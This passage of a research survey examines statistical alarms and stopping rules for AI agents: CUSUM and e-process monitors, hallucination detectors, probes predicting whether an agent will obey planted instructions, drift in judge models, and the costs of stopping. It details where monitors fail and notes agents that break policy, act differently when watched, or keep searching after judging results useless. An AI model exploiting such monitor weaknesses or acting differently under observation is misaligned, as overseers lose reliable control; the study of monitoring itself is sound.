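This pattern would make sense if accumulating evidence helps, since a sum takes time to grow. But the two monitors also score individual steps differently, so memory may not explain the whole gap. On two collections of short sessions, the memoryless monitor ranked failing sessions above healthy ones more reliably. Dubey also found that another network, once given the same separate sums, overtook the echo-state network, which suggests that the way of accumulating surprise matters more than the choice of network.

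The monitor didn't always keep false alarms within the 5% limit. In a later comparison, it caught 54% of failures but gave false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy sessions (17%), which would be very unlikely if the true rate were 5%. Dubey treats 15 healthy sessions as enough to calibrate a monitor, but a 5% limit requires 19. Simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, caught 60% of the same failures with no false alarms, but they work only where the task provides something to recompute.

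Results on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent sessions, were much weaker. At the 5% budget, the monitor detected 4.8% of failures, no better than raising alarms at random. In sessions with at least nine steps left after the failure began, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor. Only 53 of the 771 failing sessions had that many steps left, and 61% of the 771 ended within three steps of the failure's start.

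Detection might improve in longer sessions because the sums would have more time to grow. But most of Dubey's sessions were short, so they can't show how often healthy sessions would trigger alarms over thousands of steps. An agent that works for hours also has plenty of time to drift slowly from its goal. Every monitor based on surprise at each step missed this kind of drift, because each step looked normal given the one before.

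### How much accumulation contributes

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) separated the benefit of accumulating evidence from the benefit of a better score. The study used written answers from language models, not agent sessions. Human annotators had marked hallucinated passages, where the model made things up. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 had at least one such passage, and the detectors had to raise an alarm soon after the first one began.

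All the detectors used the same 33 measurements per token and had an average run length of 100 tokens. The starting point was a linear score that judged each token separately and took 30.8 tokens on average to raise an alarm. Itkin then improved it in three steps:

| Change | Reduction in delay, tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear score for each token | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| Accumulation with a CUSUM | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
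| Recurrent network that also uses earlier tokens as context | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

The final delay was 11.5 tokens. Two thirds of the improvement came from the better score and less than a quarter from accumulation, while the benefit of context could be due to chance. Retraining with five random seeds gave similar results, and on average accumulation reduced the delay by 3.4 tokens and context by 0.9.

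These delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught. The nonlinear score without a CUSUM caught 40%, while the recurrent network with one caught 24%, so part of the network's speed may come from missing the harder cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, average delays were 56 to 66 tokens, which makes the differences between detectors less impressive than they appear in the table.

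The detectors were also far from the theoretical limit. Itkin estimated that the 33 measurements supply 3.5 units of log evidence per hallucinated token, which would allow a delay of (ln 100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The network's score captured only 0.78 units per token. Recalibrating the score could not help, because multiplying every score by a constant changes the threshold but not the delay. Adding measurements of whether the model contradicted itself on repeated attempts did not help either, although they contained new information.

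An average run length of 100 tokens also allows frequent false alarms. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came independently, about 70% of clean answers would trigger at least one. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a session of 100,000 tokens, the average run length would have to be about 2 million. The detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average run length, so it would rise from 11.5 tokens to about 36. The average hallucinated passage in Itkin's data lasted only about 11 tokens, so most would end before the CUSUM could raise an alarm. In sessions lasting hours, a CUSUM is therefore better suited to detecting an agent stuck in a loop than one that makes a single false statement and then continues normally.

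## Experiments on stopping once an answer has settled

An agent can waste effort even when nothing has gone wrong. More work will not change the result if the agent already has its final answer, or if the question has no answer because the user left out a necessary fact.

The null hypothesis in these experiments is usually that more work is still worthwhile. A false alarm then means stopping when more work would have improved the answer, and a missed detection means continuing with work that changes nothing. Most users would want a limit on false alarms, because these reduce accuracy, while missed detections only waste time and money.

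A monitor can check whether an answer has settled by asking the question several times from scratch and seeing whether the answers agree, or by following one chain of reasoning and seeing whether its answer stops changing. Fresh samples are independent given the question, so ten attempts that all end in 42 are ten pieces of evidence about what the model tends to answer. Successive steps of one chain depend on earlier ones, so if the answer stays at 42 for ten paragraphs, the model may have made one mistake in the first paragraph and built on it in the other nine.

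### Repeated samples and a lead of three

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample 40 or more answers and take the most frequent one. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the SPRT to stop sampling sooner. The null hypothesis is that the two most frequent answers are equally likely. Under the alternative, the leading answer gets 50.01% of the samples that give one of those two.

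ConSol was tested with two OpenAI models on competition problems (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The savings are relative to 40 samples per question.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
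| AIME 2024, o3-mini, high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini, low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain in the first row amounts to three problems. ConSol could also draw up to 256 samples for a hard problem.

The method reduces the number of samples, but it does not limit false positives to 5%. Lee and colleagues set α to 5% and β to 94.9976%, which puts Wald's upper boundary, (1 − β)/α, at about 1.0005. Each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002 and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.9998, so sampling stops as soon as the leader is three votes ahead. The ratio cannot reach the lower boundary within 256 samples, because the method always treats whichever answer is ahead as the leader.

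If two answers are equally likely, one of them will almost certainly get three votes ahead, after nine votes on average. ConSol therefore nearly always declares a dominant answer when none exists. The samples are independent, as the test assumes, so the errors come from the settings and from testing whichever answer happens to lead. If the operator kept the settings but chose which answer to test before sampling, the test would reject that answer as soon as it fell one vote behind. Two equally likely answers would then produce a false positive 25% of the time, still five times the limit. With a more usual alternative hypothesis of 60% and a β of 10%, the test would need 16 unanimous samples to declare a dominant answer.

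Stopping once an answer leads by three votes is still a sensible rule of thumb when one answer dominates, as one usually did for o3-mini. If the better answer gets 80% of the votes cast for the top two, it reaches that lead first 98.5% of the time. With a 60% share, it does so only 77% of the time.

Guaranteeing a limit on the error rate takes more samples. Even if the operator names the candidate answer in advance, a 5% limit requires at least five unanimous samples, because if two answers were equally likely, four samples in a row would match the candidate 6.25% of the time. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test the null hypothesis that some other answer, including one that has not appeared yet, is at least as common as the named one. They checked the error rate by naming the runner-up as the candidate. Across two open models and three sets of questions, the false-certification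 rate was 5.2% in one of the six combinations, slightly above the 5% limit, and at most 1.2% in the other five. For one model, whose answers to emergency-room questions were concentrated, the test needed about 12 samples on average on those questions.

Other certificates need too many samples to be useful. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that can't stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, even if they all agree, so it saves no samples within the paper's budget of 20. All of these tests concern the model's most frequent answer, which can be wrong.

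### Samples that share a beginning

Suppose an operator restarts an agent ten times from step 30 of the same session. The ten results are independent only given the first 30 steps, and any mistake in those steps affects all ten. If the results agree, the operator learns what the agent tends to conclude after those steps, but not what it would conclude if it started from the beginning.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, show that an e-process remains valid here, but only for the narrower claim. The same distinction applies when an operator combines results from different questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems and tested whether the model's probability of giving a previously chosen answer was above one half. At a 5% level, the evidence crossed the threshold on 24% of the problems, although the chosen answer's estimated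 probability averaged only 42.5% across all of them.

This doesn't violate the guarantee, since some problems do have a dominant answer. But it would be a mistake to treat a crossing on one problem as evidence about the model's reliability on the whole set. Answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.48, so even unlimited samples from one problem give no more information about the average than two independent samples would. For a fixed number of samples, the best design is to draw each one from a different problem.

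### A stopping rule for debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* describes an SPRT that decides after each round whether to stop. A judge model scores the agreement from 0 to 1, and the null hypothesis is that another round is justified.

The main test used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters, with Claude Opus 4.6 also as the judge. It covered 200 questions from each of two datasets, GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects). A separate 40 questions from each dataset supplied two distributions of agreement scores, one from debates that ended with a wrong answer and one from debates that ended with a right one. In practice, the null hypothesis was that the models were converging on a wrong answer.

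| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, majority vote | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| SPRT, at most eight rounds | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, the SPRT stopped the debate after one round for 98% of questions. On MMLU, it let the debate run to the eight-round cap for 99.5% of questions and cost more than twice as much as five fixed rounds. A single vote with three calls did at least as well on both datasets, so there was little reason to use debate.

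The operator could have predicted the MMLU result by calculating the average log evidence per round on the 40 calibration questions. The evidence must total about 2.94 to reach a boundary at 5% error rates. On GSM8K, the average was 9.80 per round when the models were right and 2.61 when they were wrong. On MMLU, it was roughly zero when they were right and 0.10 when they were wrong, because the models agreed just as firmly on wrong options as on right ones. Even at 0.10 per round, Wald's formula gives an average of about 26 rounds, far above the cap. An operator who sees this can use the single vote instead.

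The check's reliability depends on its data, and the distribution for wrong answers is probably based on very few cases. If 99% of GSM8K debates end correctly, 40 questions will include fewer than one wrong debate on average.

Debate rounds don't meet the test's independence assumption, since the models have read the earlier answers. The paper checks the test's 5% error limit only in simulations. With independent rounds, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, well below the limit. With a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds, they rose to 6.5% and 7.2%. Error rates could be higher in real debates, because a mistake that all the debaters share can last until the end, whereas the simulated correlation fades with each round.

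### Counting expressions of uncertainty

A model may keep reasoning about a question that lacks a necessary fact. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, detect such questions from phrases like "missing information" and "cannot determine". The null hypothesis is that the question is answerable. They found 102 such phrases by comparing how four models reasoned about 200 GSM8K questions with and without the facts needed to answer them.

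Both of their stopping rules check the text every 250 tokens. The first, called Renewal, compares the number of phrases so far with the number expected in answerable questions:

Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³),

where N_t is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases. If the gaps are independent and identically distributed, Z_t is approximately normal in a long text. The rule then adjusts for repeated checks as if the checks were independent.

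Xie and colleagues acknowledge that neither independence assumption holds. The correction also covers only as many checks as the median calibration text needs, so longer texts get more checks than it allows for. Its 5% limit is therefore approximate.

The second rule, Maxwise, needs neither assumption because it applies split conformal calibration to the highest density of uncertainty phrases reached on each answerable question. Its false-alarm guarantee requires new questions to resemble the 200 GSM8K questions used for calibration, but Xie and colleagues deliberately tested the rule on questions unlike these. The table gives averages over 12 open reasoning models with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

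| Test questions | False alarms, Renewal | Power, Renewal | False alarms, Maxwise | Power, Maxwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with one value removed | 3.8% | 70% | 5.4% | 71% |
| Other elementary word problems | 2.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 49% |
| Competition problems with a missing premise | 1.1% | 71% | 3.2% | 73% |
| School and college mathematics exams | 0.8% | 66% | 2.6% | 75% |

The averages stay close to or below the promised limit, but individual models can exceed it. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Maxwise stopped 9% of answerable questions in the first set. Power is lowest on the elementary problems because many answers end before the first check at 250 tokens.

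On unanswerable questions, the two rules saved between 38% and 70% of the tokens. A length cap calibrated on the same GSM8K questions stopped work on 21% of the answerable competition problems, because those problems take longer to solve. Asking the models to say when they were unsure, or to criticise the question, had little effect.

### An e-process for a single chain

Calibration takes past examples, which an operator may not have for a new model. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule that uses none. After each paragraph, they make the model state its current answer. A stability score rises as the same answer appears in successive paragraphs, up to eight. The evidence for stopping is

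E_t = E_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t φ_t),

where φ_t is the stability score minus its own slow-moving average, and λ_t is a bet based on earlier paragraphs. The model commits to its current answer when E reaches 1/α. A second e-process gives up on the question if the score keeps falling.

The null hypothesis for the first e-process is that φ_t has a mean of zero or less, given everything so far. Under this null, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to α, even if the paragraphs are not independent. But the null concerns the score, not whether the answer is correct. If a model repeats a wrong answer for several paragraphs, its score rises and the null is false, so the inequality does not limit the chance of stopping on that answer, even though a user would want the model to continue.

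The experiments covered three open models on four sets of mathematics problems. The table shows how often the rule stopped at a wrong answer in chains that would have ended with the right one.

| | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 combinations | 18.7% | 7.9% |
| Average | 36.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest | 60.8% | 37.3% |

Every figure is above its α. The paper also derives a looser limit, α multiplied by a constant, which allows for a rising score. The measured constants range from 158 to 1,118, so this limit exceeds 100% even at α = 1%.

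Without calibration, the method therefore supports only a statement about the score, and Lee and colleagues recommend a calibration step for anyone who needs a limit on wrong answers. With at most half the tokens, the version that only commits reached 56.7% accuracy, slightly above the 54.5% of its best calibrated rival but below the 72.6% of complete chains. Those token counts include the extra answers, which would add 45–85% to the token count of a chain that ran to the end.

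### Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents can decide for themselves when to stop by controlling when a search tool failed. Agents had eight actions to answer questions that combined two facts. When the tool failed, it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result had been useful, so the question couldn't influence the agent.

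Where the researchers recorded these judgments, the agents judged 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer at this point, it got 114 right using information it already had.

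Giving the agents more information did little to make their decisions follow their judgments. When the researchers stated the action limit, the smaller models waited until the last action to stop, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches without improving success. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and showing the smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on that count.

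The researchers then enforced the rule through the program that runs the agent. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to give an answer. The table shows success averaged over six conditions, in which the tool worked, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down later.

| Agent | Unaided | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 23.7% |
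| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | 59.8% |

Part of the gain comes from giving any answer before the actions run out, since an unanswered question counts as wrong. For the three smallest models, the rule beat a version that made its "useless" judgments at random times by only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.8% when it was simply told the action limit, which was higher than its score under the enforced rule.

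Zhang and colleagues liken the rule to sequential testing, where the natural null hypothesis would be that the tool will still return something useful. However, they chose a threshold of five useless results in a row because it gave the highest success rate on 100 development questions, and they do not guarantee an error rate. Suppose each search with a working tool has an independent 50% chance of returning a useless result. Five useless results in a row would then occur in 6% of sessions with seven searches and 25% of sessions with twenty.

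Real search results are not independent either, because an agent may keep rewording the same bad query. The rule also does badly when the tool recovers just after the rule stops the agent. When the tool started working again after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14.

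## How alarm rates hold up on new data and in live use

Calibration assumes that new sessions resemble past ones. Xie considers this assumption hard to justify for a system in live use, partly because users adapt to earlier answers and retrieved documents change.

### A probe that ranks well and detects nothing

Gao tested alarms for planted instructions on the AgentDojo benchmark, with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read the planted text and before its next action, a probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao fixed PAC thresholds at 95% confidence before using the test cases, which involved different user tasks from the calibration cases.

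The agent attempted each test case ten times. It obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 cases and stayed safe at least once in 75.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% limit | Detections, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the whole request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Probe, last token only | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
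| Visible text, no probe | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token probe and visible text | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |

The averaged probe had an AUC of 0.922 on individual attempts, yet at the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. This is possible because the AUC averages over all thresholds, while an alarm uses one. For example, if 8% of safe attempts score above every unsafe attempt and the rest score below all of them, the AUC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 8% catches no unsafe attempts. Although the sample is small, the 95% interval for the probe's power is only 0% to 9%.

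At the 10% limit, the other three monitors raised nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. For the last-token probe, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration maxima, so about 5% of new cases should have exceeded it. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would be 0.17%. Several cases can share a user task, so they are probably not fully independent and the true probability is higher. A mismatch between the calibration and test cases is still the most likely explanation.

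False alarm rates also differed between kinds of task, which can't be seen from the overall rates. At the 5% limit, both false alarms from the visible-text monitor came from tasks that used the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14.3% for those tasks compared with 2.7% overall.

Thresholds held up better in two tests that classified single requests. One monitor looked for high-stakes requests, and the other predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse to answer. With the probe and visible text combined, the results were:

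| Test | AUC | False alarms, 5% limit | Power, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Power, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |

These results are more encouraging, although Gao had already seen earlier results on both benchmarks. Some requests in the refusal test had appeared in the training data, but leaving them out changed the results only slightly.

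Gao also trained a refusal probe to separate cases at low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its power at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. An operator who chooses between probes by AUC may therefore pick the worse alarm. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced power from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this training method does not reliably help.

On ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, Gao had only 23 independent healthy cases, too few to set a threshold. The test data contained 2,237 scored steps, but all steps and sessions based on one request template count as a single case, so recording more from the same templates would not have helped.

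### What ten attempts represent

In the AgentDojo results, a case counts as a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts triggered the monitor, and as a detection if at least one of its unsafe attempts did. The 31 cases with both kinds of attempt count in both columns.

These rates apply to a system that may retry a task ten times and asks a person to review the task if any attempt looks suspicious. Each attempt was a separate session, checked once, so the rates don't describe a single session, and the 20% rate doesn't result from repeated checks within one. The rates also don't apply to a monitor that ends a task at its first alarm, because the remaining attempts would never take place.

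Gao repeated the calculation with fewer attempts per case and a new threshold each time. At the 10% limit, the visible-text monitor gave:

| Attempts per case | Healthy cases | False alarms | Unsafe cases | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8.8% | 14 | 64% |
| 3 | 55 | 12.7% | 31 | 74% |
| 5 | 66 | 12.1% | 33 | 67% |
| 10 | 75 | 20.0% | 38 | 58% |

The large excess appears only with ten attempts, so the audit is weaker evidence against single-session thresholds than the headline figure suggests. The audit also can't establish that these thresholds work. When Gao used one attempt per case, the monitor's power ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which attempt was used. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten choices of attempt left enough healthy calibration cases to set a threshold.

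### Warnings shortly before a failure

The PrefixGuard monitor reads the record of a session instead of the model's activations. It converts each step into fixed fields, such as the tool, its arguments and the result. A small neural network then estimates the risk that the session will fail within the next few steps. Huang and colleagues, who built PrefixGuard, tested it on browser tasks (WebArena), customer-service conversations (τ²-Bench), coding (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench).

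Here too, higher ranking scores did not go with more early warnings. WebArena had the highest ranking score, 0.900, but its monitors gave few early warnings at a low false-alarm rate and were mainly useful for sorting sessions that were about to end. The monitors on τ²-Bench and TerminalBench gave more warnings early enough to act on, although their best ranking scores were only 0.710 and 0.557.

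The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends heavily on how common the target is. Huang and colleagues derive the best score any monitor could reach when some failures give no sign in advance. If half of the steps just before a failure show clear trouble and the other half look exactly like ordinary steps, the best possible score is 0.67 when 20% of all steps come just before a failure, and 0.86 when 60% do. The monitor is no better at recognising trouble in the second case, because to catch any share of the hidden steps it must still flag the same share of ordinary ones.

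On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate also exceeded its 10% limit at every warning horizon (the number of steps ahead the monitor tries to predict). The horizons use the same recorded sessions, so this could reflect one unlucky split of the data. The test sessions came from the same benchmarks as the calibration sessions, and Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. Errors could be larger on new kinds of tasks.

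Some alarms that would be false for a monitor meant to predict task failure may be correct for one meant to enforce policy, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. In a separate analysis of 359 retail conversations, Huang and colleagues checked whether the agent followed five rules, such as changing an order only if its status allowed the requested change. The agent broke at least one rule in 19 of 94 failing sessions (20%) and in 21 of 265 successful ones (8%). In five of those 21 successful sessions, the shop's software accepted every action even though one broke the stated policy.

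### Telling a changed product from a changed judge

The verifier can change as well as the agent. It is often a language model that its provider can update without notice, and a small change in its grades can greatly change how many sessions a fixed threshold stops. Suppose the lowest grades of healthy sessions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a threshold stops 5% of these sessions. If the verifier starts grading 0.15 lower, the same threshold stops 26%.

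In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied this problem in streams of separate answers graded by a judge model, not in the steps of a session. When the grades fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. To tell which, Li uses 200 anchor items, fixed texts that people have already rated. For every five new answers, the current judge also grades one anchor chosen at random. A change in the product can't affect these texts, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

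An e-process measures the evidence for such a shift. After each anchor, it multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(q − g),

where g is the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is a bet based on earlier gaps. This bet pays when the judge becomes more severe than expected, and a second bet with the sign reversed pays when it becomes more lenient. Separate bets cover each quality that the judge grades, with a higher threshold to allow for their number.

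The design avoids a common weakness of e-processes for agents, their reliance on an estimate of how healthy sessions behave. The original judge has graded every anchor and the operator draws the anchors at random, so the operator knows the exact average under the null hypothesis. This assumes that an unchanged judge always gives the same text the same grade. If its grades vary between calls, the operator has only an estimate of q, and the bet may be slightly unfair.

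Li compared the e-process with two other detectors on the same anchor grades. The rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the original average after every grade, at the 5% level, without correcting for the repeated tests. Li describes this as standard industry practice. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, uses a threshold set from 60 streams without drift to keep false alarms within 10%. The e-process had the same 10% limit.

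Each test used 60 streams of 1,200 answers, and any change came at answer 300. In one test, a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced the judge and graded slightly more leniently. In another, the judge received stricter instructions. Each cell gives the result for assistant answers first, then for summaries.

| | Rolling z-test | Page–Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms without drift | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
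| New judge version detected | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Stricter instructions detected | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Median delay, stricter instructions (answers) | 138, 72 | 530, 248 | 370, 205 |

The z-test's short delays are misleading. On the assistant answers, it raised an alarm in all 60 streams that had a change, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. At the alarm rate observed without drift, about two thirds of the remaining 44 streams would eventually have triggered an alarm even if the judge had not changed.

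The e-process clearly beat the Page–Hinkley detector at finding the subtle version change and didn't need streams without drift to set its threshold. However, the change came after only about 60 anchor grades. The advantage might shrink if the change came after thousands, as with any bet that runs from the start. The comparison also depends on how the Page–Hinkley detector was tuned, because that detector subtracts an allowance from each observation and can miss shifts smaller than the allowance.

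A second e-process, the product monitor, tests for a decline in the product's own grades. If the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. With the stricter instructions and a window of 300 answers, this rule gave that verdict in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. The product had also become worse in half of these streams, where Li deliberately counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The verdict is therefore a reason to distrust the product alarm, but it isn't evidence that the product is fine.

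The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge quickly. In one set of streams, an artificial change made only the judge harsher. With only 50 anchors, one graded for every 20 answers, and a window of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 streams.

An operator could regularly regrade the same recorded sessions with the current verifier. A systematic shift in the scores would mean that the old threshold needs checking. This check wouldn't detect changes in the agent or its tasks, because the recordings stay the same.

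### A threshold that moves after deployment

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold as new outcomes arrive. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. After each run, the method uses the outcome to refit the last layer of the network that scores risk. If the run succeeded, it also updates the alarm threshold τ:

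τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the run triggered an alarm and 0 if it did not, α is the target false-alarm rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold is therefore stable when there is one false alarm for every nine clean successes.

For scores between 0 and 1, the average false-alarm rate over N successes must lie within (1 + η)/(ηN) of the target, however the scores change. Here the margin is 21/N, which is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and 2.1 after 1,000, so the guarantee is of little use early on. It also covers only the average over the whole period, so the false-alarm rate can still be too high for part of it.

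Jadhav and colleagues tested the method in simulation, changing the lighting, the objects' colours, the camera position or the wear on the robot without giving the monitor any information about the change. Across six sets of tests, the method's overall false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 8.9%, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for a different monitor with a fixed threshold.

When the lighting and objects changed together, the updating monitor's false-alarm rate rose to 19–37%. In one set of tests, 78% of runs failed under this compound drift, so a block of 60 runs provided only about 13 successes for adjusting the threshold. Under the same drift, a version that updated the threshold but not the risk score had a lower false-alarm rate, 14–28%, but ranked failures less well.

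It was essential to update the alarm threshold only after successful runs. When Jadhav and colleagues updated it after every run in one set of tests, the false-alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the share of failures caught fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. Updating after every run adjusts the threshold toward an alarm rate of 10% across all runs, so even correct alarms raise it.

The evidence on false alarms comes only from simulation. The researchers also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots, and the updated score ranked failures better after the task or policy version changed. But each monitor had only five calibration runs, too few to set a 10% threshold, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate for the replayed runs.

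None of the alarms stopped a run, so the monitor always received the outcome. If alarms did stop runs, it would get no data from stopped runs that would have succeeded. Only successes without an alarm would then update the threshold, each lowering it by 0.005, until the monitor stopped almost every run. An operator could prevent this by letting a random fifth of the runs with alarms continue and counting each success among them five times. The threshold would be correct on average but would move in larger, noisier jumps.

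### Alarm rates in deployed agents

None of these experiments measured false alarms in an agent that people relied on for real work. Figures from the developers of coding agents could provide better evidence, but a false-alarm rate per action doesn't determine the rate per session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable actions, the share of healthy 200-action sessions with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%, and would be 63% if the errors were independent. The effect on users also depends on whether an alarm ends the session or only makes the agent try another action.

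To check the session-level false-alarm rate in live use, an operator can let a sample of sessions run to the end and record whether each healthy one triggered an alarm. With a 5% error limit, Wald's one-sided test would need about 145 healthy sessions on average to detect a rise in that rate from 5% to 10%. A test designed to detect a rise to 20% would need about 21. The operator can therefore detect a large rise quickly, but a moderate one may affect many users before it is detected. Xie suggests that after such a change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate under the new conditions.

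An agent may also act differently when it is watched, so false-alarm rates measured on unmonitored sessions may not apply once the monitor is running.

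## The costs of stopping too early and too late

Whether an operator should act on an alarm depends on the session's remaining chance of success, the value of a success and the cost of finishing.

### Comparing the two losses

The operator should stop when continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. Suppose a success is worth 100, finishing the session would cost another 20, and the chance of success is p. Continuing has an expected value of 100p − 20 and stopping has a value of zero, so stopping is better if p is below 20%. Money already spent doesn't affect the comparison, because the operator can't recover it either way. If finishing costs only 2, the break-even chance falls to 2%, so the operator needs much stronger evidence of failure to stop a session near its end than to stop it early.

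This rule treats the decision as final, but an operator who can check again may be right to continue even when p is below 20%. Suppose p is 15% and the operator can spend 5 of the remaining 20 on a test. The test has a 25% chance of raising p to 60%, and otherwise p falls to zero. Continuing only after a good result gains 0.25 × (60 − 15) − 5 = 6.25 on average, whereas committing to the full 20 loses an average of 5.

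The option to restart makes stopping more attractive. If a fresh session costs 30 and succeeds half the time, it is worth 20 on average. The operator should then replace the current session if 100p − 20 is below 20, that is, if p is below 40%. This assumes that the replacement gets its own budget. If the two sessions share a budget, the replacement must be more likely than the current session to succeed with what is left. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 75,000-token budget. Stopping after 20,000 tokens leaves 55,000, which is enough for a replacement that needs 50,000 but not for one that needs 60,000.

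The 40% threshold is also based on the assumption that a second session is no less likely to succeed when the first goes badly. If the first is going badly because the task is hard, the second will probably go badly too.

### The same alarm at different failure rates

In the example without a restart, stopping a failing session saves 20. Stopping a healthy one also saves 20 but forfeits a success worth 100, for a net loss of 80. Stopping at an alarm is therefore worthwhile only if at least 80% of alarms are correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 sessions if the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate and 60% power.

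| Sessions that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% | −3,680 |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% | −800 |
| 25% | 150 | 37.5 | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92% | +4,000 |

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 0.60/0.05 = 12 in every row, but the odds before the alarm differ. A monitor that lowers costs with a weak agent can therefore raise them after the developer switches to a better agent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* shows this effect in real coding sessions. At a 5% false-alarm target, 88% of its monitor's alarms were correct for Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 48% of its tasks, but only 70% were correct for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 67%. The monitor also caught a smaller share of Gemini's failures, which explains part of the drop.

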